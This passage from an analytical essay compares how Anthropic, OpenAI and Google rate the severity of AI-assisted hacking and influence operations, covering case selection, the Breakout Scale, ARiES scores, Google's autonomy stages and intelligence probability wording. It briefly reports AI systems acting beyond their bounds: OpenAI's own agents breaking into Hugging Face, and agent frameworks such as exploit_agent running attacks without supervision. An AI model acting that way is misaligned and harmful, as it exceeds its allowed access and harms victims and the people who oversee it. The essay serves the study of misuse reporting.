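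Stolen and resold access adds to the confusion. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who used other customers' stolen keys for a month, mixing the attacks with the owners' legitimate traffic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. Through those requests, Anthropic saw surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had no reason to think Claude was involved.

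If companies disagree because each sees only part of the evidence, their assessments should change when they pool it. That happened with "Stop News", when outside research led OpenAI to lower its rating. But a broad view does not necessarily lead a company to use strong language. Google already had a broad view through its ownership of Mandiant when it wrote in February 2026 that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agentic tools.

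A better test would need two companies that had banned the same actor. Each would write a verdict, exchange evidence with the other and write a second verdict. Any change between a company's first and second verdicts would measure the effect of visibility.

### Publishing the most notable cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers only its most notable cases. Scripps News reported that Flossman was describing every case OpenAI had disrupted when he called the gains "incremental". A summary of all cases would sound milder than a selection of the worst ones even if both companies faced identical attackers.

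Publishing only the highest-scoring cases can make a company's banned accounts look much more severe than they are. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts with a mean risk score of 47 out of 100, close to the mean of 46.8 in Guru and colleagues' study. If the scores follow a bell curve with about two-thirds between 35 and 59, the ten highest will average about 79. If the company publishes only those ten, a reader who takes them as typical will overestimate the mean by about 32 points.

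Now suppose the company bans 10,000 accounts the next year, with the same mix of scores, and again publishes the worst ten. Their average will be about 87. The published cases look eight points worse, even though the typical attacker has not changed, because the company drew its ten cases from a larger pool. The pool could grow this way if the company gained users or improved its detection.

Anthropic's own publications differ as we would expect from this explanation. In the study of 832 accounts, 69 percent used AI to develop attack tools or similar capabilities, and only 6.5 percent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. In the September 2026 case studies, AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations. Part of that difference may reflect a real change over time, because the study ended in March 2026 and the case studies run to August. Still,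 the study's typical account, which used AI mostly to prepare attacks, is much closer to the cases OpenAI called incremental than to GTG-1002.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because investigators had enough detail to classify their techniques, so the sample probably favours more active accounts. A company could measure the effect of selection by grading a random sample of banned accounts alongside its published cases. If selection explains most of the disagreement, random samples from different companies should look more alike than their published cases do.

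### Different products, users and dates

The descriptions may differ partly because the companies are accurately reporting different behaviour. In the Anthropic study, 80 percent of the actors misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. The phishing group mainly asked ChatGPT for emails and pieces of code. A company will see more autonomous attacks if the attackers using its products prefer an agent.

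In the study, actors who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only the coding agent had "statistically indistinguishable" risk profiles. That makes the product a less likely cause of the differences, though a comparison within one company cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic attract different attackers.

Change over time is a better-supported explanation. Better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores that Guru and colleagues found, but actors also used models less to build tools and more to carry out live operations, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Google's *AI risk and resilience* likewise describes 2025 as beginning with "low-level augmentation" and reaching AI-orchestrated espionage by November.

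More capable models may have caused some of this, but attackers did not need the strongest ones. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos.

Timing helps explain why OpenAI's October 2025 verdict differs from Google's November 2026 verdict. It explains much less of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2025, because Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 before OpenAI published its October report.

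Raters could distinguish a change in attackers from a change in standards by grading old and new cases together with the dates removed. If the new cases still score higher, attackers have probably become more dangerous. If old and new cases score alike but the published descriptions have become stronger, the companies' standards have changed.

### What the companies stand to gain

Google sells protection against the attacks it describes. It titled the web page for its November 2026 announcement "Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense". Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google presented AI Threat Defense, a product that combines Gemini with Mandiant's expertise, as a response to the danger.

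Google's headline also seems more severe than the grade it gave the threat. According to Mancini, Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. In the same announcement, Google described attackers building attacks "all without human involvement". Google may have meant that its most advanced case was fully automated while the general threat was not. It also published Hultquist's more restrained assessment, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to promote fear.

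OpenAI has policy aims. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for spreading AI-powered defence, says that malicious actors are using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". This sounds graver than "incremental efficiency", but it came six months later, and attackers can scale up known methods without gaining a new capability. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a covert campaign against American data centres. The company's business depends on these data centres, so it had an interest in exposing the campaign, but that interest has no bearing on whether its findings are correct.

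In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs mentions accusations that AI companies are generating panic to show how powerful their models are. Combs also quotes an X user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's statements. That complaint has merit, because outsiders cannot inspect the transcripts. It applies less to the Russian hotel campaign, where Microsoft had independently described the same method and Anthropic published indicators that defenders could check.

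Anthropic, however, says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes to help other developers, governments and civil society recognise similar threats. Critics who call this self-promotion overlook that disclosure also has a downside for the company, since a report that spies used Claude shows customers and lawmakers that Claude is useful to spies.

Legal risk may also influence the wording, but it is unclear whether it makes descriptions stronger or milder. Mancini reports that after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California's attorney general sued the company and accused it of disregarding public safety and lacking transparency. The case did not concern misuse by customers, but it gives AI companies reason to consider how a threat report might read in court. Calling misuse a "significant escalation" could look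 like admitting that a product caused harm, but if serious harm emerged later, calling it "incremental" could look like concealment.

A worried analyst, a salesperson and a lobbyist could all have called GTG-1002 a "significant escalation", so readers can't infer the motive from the phrase. Outsiders could test for overstatement by grading the bare facts of each case, with the company's name and adjectives removed, and comparing their grades with the published language. If one company's language were consistently stronger than the grades, that would establish a pattern of overstatement, but it would not show whether the company wanted sales, wanted new laws or was sincerely alarmed.

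### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes by how well the evidence supports them as explanations for differences between companies.

| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Could a shared scale remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Strong: the companies' own findings fit one another's verdicts | Yes, with a separate score for each dimension |
| Selection of cases | Strong: Anthropic states it, and its broader data look milder | No |
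| Different baselines | Fairly strong: the wording shows them, but their effect is unmeasured | Yes, if the scale fixes the baseline |
| Products, users and dates | Fairly strong for dates, weak for products and users | No, and it should not |
| Visibility | Moderate: the gaps are certain, but few known verdicts have changed | Only in part |
| Incentives | Weak: the interests are real, but their effect on verdicts is unproven | Only in part |

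A shared scale would help most with differences in question and baseline, because these are matters of definition. It could also require analysts to mark what they could not see, so that readers could tell "no evidence of harm" from "no harm". Filling those gaps would take evidence from other companies and from victims. Selective publication needs a different remedy, such as publishing the number of cases at every grade, because a company that publishes only extreme cases can grade them all correctly and still give a misleading picture of misuse overall.

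A severity scale should show differences between attackers, and it can do so only if its standards stay fixed from year to year. Incentives would influence a company's descriptions less if it had to choose a defined grade instead of an adjective, but in a borderline case it could still pick whichever grade suited it.

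## The severity scales companies now use

Companies already have some ways to describe the severity of misuse besides adjectives. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Anthropic scores accounts involved in hacking with ARiES, its AI Risk Enablement Score. Google has begun to assign a numbered stage to the threat from AI-assisted attacks.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, a researcher of online propaganda who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Researchers can rarely show that an influence operation changed anybody's mind, so Nimmo proposed rating an operation by where its material appears and who passes it on, which researchers can observe while the operation is still running. A breakout happens when people outside the operation spread its material beyond the community where the operators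 planted it.

| Category | What investigators observe |
|---|---|
| 1 | Activity on one platform, with no spread beyond the original community |
| 2 | Several platforms but no spread to new communities, or one platform with such spread |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to new communities |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
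| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

To rate an operation, an investigator first finds its accounts, channels and websites and notes which platforms they use. The investigator then separates real people's reactions from those of the operation's own fake accounts, because only real people can produce a breakout. Next, the investigator looks for news coverage, prominent people who shared the material, and any action that followed. The operation's rating is the highest category whose conditions it meets.

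OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns at the bottom of the scale. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked them to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated the activity Category 1, "activity spanning one platform, with no evidence of breakout". Most of the posts it found drew little or no reaction.

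The rating comes at the end of the account of "Tech and Tariffs" and fits that campaign, whose posts OpenAI found on X. It fits "Data Center Bandwagon" less well, because OpenAI writes that this campaign's material appeared on multiple social media platforms. That puts a campaign in Category 2 even if nobody outside the operation spreads its material. If OpenAI meant the rating to cover both campaigns, another analyst could use the same report to rate "Data Center Bandwagon" one category higher, without any evidence that it reached more people.

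"Dark Clark", the Russian operation with the sham research centre, was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5, near the top of the scale. Under Nimmo's definition, Category 5 means that prominent people amplified the material. If the operators had written their internal reports by hand instead of with OpenAI's models, the centre's articles could have spread just as widely, and the rating would have been the same.

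In the Chinese campaigns, by contrast, operators used ChatGPT to write the comments and make the pictures they posted. AI was central to what the public could see, but hardly anyone reacted. Using the categories to rank these cases by how much AI mattered would therefore put them in the wrong order.

In the middle of the scale, too, an operation's spread doesn't reliably indicate how much it used AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers operators who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by their sovereignty. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Its models had written none of the website's articles. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, along with replies and logos.

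OpenAI rated this operation at the lower end of Category 3, but wrote that it was significant less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built. The scale doesn't measure infrastructure, so an elaborate false institution with few readers gets the same rating as a clumsy one with equally few.

The boundary between Categories 2 and 3 depends on whether real people reacted, which analysts often have to judge from weak evidence. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a Chinese-language operation whose most-followed X account had 17,000 followers. OpenAI treated that number with caution because the account was created in 2014, posted for three days under another name, and then posted nothing until mid-2024. Hijacked accounts often have this kind of history. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2.

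The Burke Institute operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI saw "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". OpenAI did not explain how it had checked that those followers were real. An analyst who distrusted the Telegram followers as much as those on X might have chosen Category 2.

"VAGue Focus" also had a covert side that the scale cannot measure. Its operators described their news outlets and consultancy as a cover for collecting intelligence. They used ChatGPT to translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI rated only "the public-facing part" and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest. One successful approach to an official could do more damage than thousands of posts, but the operation would stay in Category 2 because the approach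 would happen in private.

OpenAI often adds a position within a category, such as "low end" or "top end". Nimmo's categories do not define these positions, so they depend on the analyst's own idea of a typical case. Category 6 combines a result with a type of content, so under a literal reading, a call for violence that nobody sees ranks above a false story that every national newspaper repeats.

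### What ATT&CK records about an attack

Hacking cases need different evidence, and much of it uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the catalogue, which sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's aims at each point) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). For example, "lateral movement" is the tactic of getting from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and using a remote-login service is one technique for it. Each technique has a number, so two companies can tell whether they have seen the same method.

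Guru and colleagues summarized what the user of each of the 832 banned accounts in their study had done, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics. The method can record only what the summary mentions, so a user whose summary lacks detail will appear to have used fewer techniques.

Every observation matched an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, but the catalogue had no entry for orchestration, the way an attacker links separate steps into an operation. ATT&CK can record that an intruder searched a network and then copied files. It can't record that a model chose which files to copy, changed course when a step failed and continued without asking anyone. It also produces the same list for a team that spends three months on thirty techniques as for a model that works through them in an afternoon.

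That is why Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002's techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk actors. They propose adding categories to ATT&CK for autonomous behaviour and decision-making, and Anthropic is discussing such changes with MITRE. Until ATT&CK has these categories, analysts need a second measure to record orchestration.

### How ARiES produces a score

Anthropic developed ARiES as that second measure and published it in June 2026. The score combines three components:

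- the actor's threat profile
- the model's contribution to the harm the actor requested
- the observed or potential impact

Anthropic judges these components using its safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) along with public and internal intelligence about attackers. It adds the components to get a score from 0 to 100, then assigns the account to a low, medium, high or critical tier.

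Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying factors. One common formula is threat × vulnerability × impact, which gives zero if any factor is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks a necessary element fails. But Anthropic wanted to know which actors and techniques deserve defenders' attention, and multiplication can hide a serious case by scoring it zero because of a single factor.

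Guru and colleagues give two examples in which multiplying the factors would give a risk of zero. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce attack code that can spread by itself. The result would be zero because the user had no harmful intent, even though the model helped make the code. In the second, somebody deliberately builds working malware, but investigators have found no victim. The company would still want to catch this person early.

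The effect is easier to see with numbers. Let *a* be the actor's threat profile, *m* the model's contribution and *i* the impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the two methods are:

- added score = 100 × (*a* + *m* + *i*) ÷ 3
- multiplied score = 100 × *a* × *m* × *i*

The accounts below and the equal weights are invented. The main example is a malware builder with clear intent, a lot of help from the model and only slight signs of impact.

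| Invented account | *a* | *m* | *i* | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware builder | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Same person, no impact | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Middling on everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | 21.6 |
| Expert spy who barely used the model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67 | 0 |

Multiplying fractions gives small numbers, so the order of the accounts matters more than the size of their scores. The malware builder and the middling account score the same under addition, but the middling account scores three times higher under multiplication. If the malware builder's slight signs of impact turn out to be a mistake, its score drops by three points under addition and falls to zero under multiplication.

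The expert spy did great damage without meaningful help from the model, but has the highest added score in the table. That score is reasonable for a defender deciding whom to watch, but misleading for a policymaker who wants to know how much AI contributed. The multiplied score of zero is a better measure of AI's contribution.

Anthropic sometimes conflates these purposes when describing ARiES. Guru and colleagues write in one place that it assesses how much AI assistance helped actors plan their attacks. In their note on the formula, they say the scores measure "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is". The second description fits better, because two of the three components do not measure the model's help.

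The weights matter too. If impact counted for half of the added score and the other two components for a quarter each, the malware builder would fall from 60 to 47.5, while the middling account would stay at 60. Anthropic's note on the formula explains why it adds the components but gives neither the weights nor the scores that separate the tiers. An outsider who disagreed with a rating could not tell from the note whether the cause was the evidence or the arithmetic.

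### What the ARiES results can support

The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, but a change in the share above a line can look more dramatic than the change in the scores themselves. If scores follow the bell curve supposed earlier, with about two-thirds of accounts within 12 points of the mean, an average rise of only seven points would be enough to produce that increase. A seven-point rise may still be important, but readers would get very different impressions of the same data from "up by seven points out of 100" and "up by a factor of 1.7."

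ARiES gives little weight to some signs that analysts have long used. Guru and colleagues tested whether technically skilled actors had higher scores. Because skill is part of the score, they removed it first, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, close to the 0.27 for the number of techniques. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a simple linear model, skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7 percent.

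These correlations may be lower than they would be among all users. Anthropic had banned every account in the sample, and investigators had enough detail on each to classify its techniques, so the sample leaves out harmless and barely active accounts. A narrow sample often weakens a correlation. For example, height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. The results still suggest that skill and breadth are poor ways to rank accounts that investigators already consider malicious.

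Removing skill from the score hardly changed the ranking. The top six actors stayed in the same order, and the correlation between the old and new rankings of all 832 was 0.96. The score therefore does not just measure skill. But the test compares ARiES with a slightly altered version of itself, so it cannot show whether either version identifies the most dangerous actors.

A similar problem affects the finding about lateral movement. The 54 actors who used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues call it the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. They also write that lateral movement is among the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring". If that weight enters an actor's score, the formula itself produces part of the link between lateral movement and higher scores. They removed skill from the score before testing how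 the two were related, but they report no equivalent correction for lateral movement.

If the three components add up to 100, GTG-1002's score of 100 required the maximum on each, including impact, although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The importance of the targets may explain this, since impact can be potential as well as observed, but the study gives only the total, not the component scores. And because 100 is the maximum, a later group that broke into ten times as many organisations could not score higher than this 2025 case.

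The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. A group that spreads its work over five accounts could score lower on each than a group that does the same work from one. To compare companies, analysts would need a rule for when to combine accounts before scoring.

Guru and colleagues do not report a test in which two analysts independently scored the same account. Software may make parts of the process highly repeatable, but somebody or something still has to decide what goes into an account's summary and how much potential impact an unused piece of malware has. Until Anthropic publishes such a test, readers cannot tell whether the difference between a score of 55 and a score of 65 comes from the accounts or from the people who scored them.

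### Google's Stage 5

Google's stages are the hardest of these ratings to use. Mancini gives the definition of Stage 5, in which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved, but does not list the other stages, state how many there are or explain where they come from. Stage 5 would mean something quite different on a five-stage scale than on a ten-stage one.

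The definition implies that the stages measure autonomy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report also suggests this, since it opens by describing a move from "basic prompting" to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together. But a reader who knows only Stage 5 cannot tell what would count as Stage 4 or Stage 6.

It is also unclear what Google is rating. The Breakout Scale rates one operation and ARiES rates an account or actor, but Mancini describes Stage 5 as the level of the threat as a whole. That could mean the most advanced attack Google has seen or what attackers commonly do.

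Whether the stage follows the most advanced case or common practice would have made a large difference in 2026. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that Google's September report had found no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. In November Google reported exploit_agent, which investigators had found on a single exposed server. That one discovery could raise the stage for the whole world under the first rule, while under the second Google would need to know how many attackers use such systems.

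The cases in Google's November findings vary widely in how much was automated. In an intrusion against the American aerospace sector, the attackers used CAIRN, one of several AI frameworks that Riley describes as automating separate steps. Another group used a system built on PentAGI to look for weaknesses at organisations across Asia. The exploit_agent system ran every stage by itself.

A fully automated system may still fit Stage 5, even though that stage involves a human operator. Otto reports that exploit_agent's settings included a comment with instructions for whoever installed it on where to enter the keys that give access to the AI models. So a person had set the system up, even if nobody directed it afterwards. Two careful analysts could place exploit_agent at different stages, depending on how they define "operator". If the term includes the person who set the system up, exploit_agent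 fits Stage 5. If it means somebody who makes decisions during the attack, exploit_agent belongs at a higher stage, assuming there is one.

Even a fully defined autonomy scale would not measure danger. Google did not disclose how many victims exploit_agent had, but it highlighted another campaign that hit hundreds of organisations using the print-management software PaperCut. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), those attackers used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. An analyst ranking the two by autonomy would probably put exploit_agent first, even though the PaperCut campaign has far more confirmed victims.

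Autonomy can also make attackers easier to catch. Riley reports that these frameworks leave a noisy trail when they run without restrictions, which for now helps defenders detect them. An attacker who keeps a person in charge might be rated at a lower stage yet stay hidden for longer.

### Why the numbers do not convert

The three scales differ in what they rate, the unit they apply to and the evidence they need. The entries for Google's stages are partly inferred from the published definition of Stage 5.

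| Scale | What it rates | Unit | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout Scale | Spread | One influence operation | Category 1 to 6 | Posts, real people's reactions, media coverage, later action |
| ARiES | Concern | One account or actor | 0 to 100, in four tiers | Use of Claude, safety classifiers, threat intelligence |
| Google's stages | Autonomy | Apparently the threat as a whole | A numbered stage | Break-in investigations, misuse of Gemini, Google's own research |

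A Breakout Scale category cannot be converted to an ARiES score by simple proportion, because ARiES scores include the model's contribution and Breakout Scale categories do not. Under proportional conversion, Category 5 out of 6 for "Dark Clark" would become 83 out of 100, but that number would not reflect the model's small contribution to the operation.

A more sophisticated formula would not help. An influence operation whose false story a government minister repeats belongs in Category 5, whether people wrote and posted everything or a model ran the operation without supervision. The first kind of operation has no autonomy and the second has a great deal. A formula that starts from "Category 5" gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

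The same problem arises when comparing ARiES scores with Google's stages. GTG-1002, which scored 100 on ARiES, appears to fit the published definition of Stage 5, since Claude carried out several parts of the attack and people approved the main steps. If an analyst treated Stage 5 as equal to 100, a fully autonomous attack at a higher stage could not receive a higher score. A clumsy system that ran by itself and broke into nothing might also reach a high stage, but its low impact would lower its ARiES score.

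Researchers sometimes link two scales by applying both to the same cases and comparing the results. That isn't possible with the published ratings because they don't cover the same cases. The ARiES study covers accounts that broke Anthropic's rules on hacking, OpenAI applies the Breakout Scale to influence operations, and Google's published stage describes the threat in general. Even a large set of shared cases could show only how the scores tend to move together. Researchers still couldn't work out how autonomous a particular attack was from how far it spread.

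The Breakout categories only rank operations, so the distance from Category 1 to Category 2 need not equal the distance from Category 4 to Category 5. An average category of 3.5 for a year's operations would therefore mean little. Nothing published shows that an account with 80 points on ARiES is twice as concerning as one with 40, although a scale that runs to 100 looks more like a measurement.

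Government scores for cyber incidents try to measure the damage to victims, which none of the three company scales isolates. The Breakout Scale comes closest at Category 6, where an operation leads to concrete action. ARiES combines damage that has happened with damage that might happen. The third scale tracks stages of autonomy, which can rise even as the number of victims falls.

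## Stating probability and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies found that their analysts could approve a phrase without agreeing on what it meant, long before AI companies differed over "incremental" and "escalation". The agencies responded by giving each probability word a fixed numerical range and reporting confidence separately. Psychologists have since tested how well readers understand these words, and the results suggest which parts of the method AI companies should copy.

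### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning staff had assumed much lower odds.

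Kent then asked the rest of the board the same question. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that they had all agreed to the same sentence, but each had meant something different by it. The lowest odds given were about 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and gave odds to each, but the evidence available to analysts could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds instead and defined only five levels: "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for important things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed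 no adjective in front of it, which ruled out the phrase "serious possibility".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the scheme because they thought that artificial definitions gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the distinctions anyway. Others already had their own scales. Specialists who interpreted aerial photographs, for example, used "possible" roughly where Kent used "probable", and "probable" where he used "almost certain". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms. According to a later introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

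### The American and British scales

Official scales for stating probability spread after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war. *Words or numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), a review of the research, found that virtually all the intelligence organisations that set rules chose a list of words, usually tied to numerical ranges.

The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Britain's equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

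| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
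| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The scales agree closely near the top but less well in the middle. An analyst who puts a claim at 42 percent would call it "unlikely" under the American rules and a "realistic possibility" under the British ones. Many readers would prepare for a "realistic possibility" but ignore something called "unlikely". Kent had already worried that "unlikely" would make a 30 percent chance of something important sound too small.

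Neighbouring American ranges share an endpoint, so 80 percent could be "likely" or "very likely". But the British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who believes a claim is 78 percent probable has to round up or down.

ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing its two sets of terms. Analysts who do mix them must add a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing. PHIA tells analysts to explain any probability wording that does not come from the Yardstick. A company could therefore follow the principle using its own words, provided it defined them.

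### Why confidence needs its own statement

Two analysts can give the same probability on evidence of very different strength, so both countries' rules also cover analytic confidence. PHIA defines it by the "soundness and stability of the foundations" under a probability. Analysts rate it High, Moderate or Low after considering three things:

- the information base, meaning the sources behind the judgement
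- analytical rigour, meaning how the analysts examined that information
- complexity and volatility, meaning how hard the subject is and how fast it is changing

A written statement accompanies the rating and explains what causes the remaining uncertainty, how that affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would raise confidence. PHIA's public guidance describes the criteria but gives no cut-offs between the three ratings.

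The American directive is vaguer and does not define high, moderate or low confidence. ODNI says confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the main American estimates, has used its own definitions. High confidence generally means the information is high-quality or the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or not well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary, or the sources have serious problems.

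ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the group is likely state-backed" breaks this rule. Some readers will take "high confidence" to mean that the probability is near the top of the "likely" range, while others will take it as a comment on the evidence. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "The group is likely (55–80%) to be state-backed. We have high confidence in this judgement because two independent sources support it."

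Probability and confidence are related even when an analyst states them in separate sentences. A weak source should lower the analyst's confidence and usually also move the probability away from the extremes. An analyst could hardly call a claim almost certain and honestly report low confidence in that judgement. The confidence rating therefore adds little by itself, and readers learn more from the reason for it and from what evidence would change the estimate.

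### What readers make of the words

The largest experiment used reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that has its own scale of probability words. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues published results from 25 samples of the public, in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counts almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the sentences with a table translating the words into probability ranges, or the sentences with the range printed beside each probability word.

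In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent, but according to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70 percent. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of correct readings.

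A separate analysis suggested that the IPCC's choice of ranges was partly at fault. Budescu and other colleagues derived new ranges from what Americans said the words meant in everyday use, then tested them against the answers of British and Australian participants. About 40 percent of those answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. PHIA says it also chose its ranges to match ordinary readers' understanding as closely as possible.

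Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Verbal probabilities*, using the terms from Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from published American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full table, and a third could see the range by hovering over the word. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

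Wintle and colleagues then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent and the directive defines it as 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent for people who saw only words, 39 percent with the linked table, 40 percent with the mouse-over and 66 percent with brackets.

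The table had little effect partly because people rarely used it. Of those who had the link, 47 percent clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. But even among people who opened the table at least once, the overlap was only 44 percent.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked whether verbal probability terms were needed. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read an invented intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. Its probabilities came from NATO's five-term scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "highly likely" means more than 90 percent. Some participants saw a term, others saw a term with its range, and others saw only the range.

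Mandel and Irwin also changed the measure. Under Wintle and colleagues' formula, someone who reads "even chance" as 45 to 55 percent scores only 50 percent against NATO's range of 40 to 60, which contains the whole answer. Mandel and Irwin divided the overlap by the width of the participant's range, so the same answer scores 100 percent. Because the formulas differ, the two rows below are not comparable.

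| Experiment | Word only | Word, with a table available | Word and range together | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | 32% | 39% | 66% | Not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | Not tested | 40% | 72% | 75% |

The difference between 72 and 75 percent was not statistically significant, so adding the word to the range neither helped nor hurt. When given the word without the range, the typical reader put both "likely" and "unlikely" at about 50 percent, and more than a third gave an answer between 49 and 51. These readers had all seen NATO's table at the start and could look at it again before answering.

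AI companies should therefore put the numeric range in the sentence itself, because a glossary at the back of a threat report would do little to help readers. However, a participant in these experiments who sees "60–90%" and is asked to estimate the writer's probability can simply repeat the numbers, so a high score doesn't show that people make better decisions with ranges. Even with the range in front of them, about three in ten of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate outside it. Most people in these studies were not security professionals, who might do better.

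But professional training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who judged how likely each person in a network chart was to belong to an insurgent group. The links in the chart were marked with probability words, shades of grey or different thicknesses. Participants' judgments varied widely with all three formats, and they did not fully follow the official meanings of the words. They were working in a second language, which may have made the words harder to interpret, but readers of threat reports often work in a second language too.

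### The case against numbers

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look more precise than it is. The same objection applies to threat reports, because no investigator can show that the chance of state involvement is 72 percent rather than 74.

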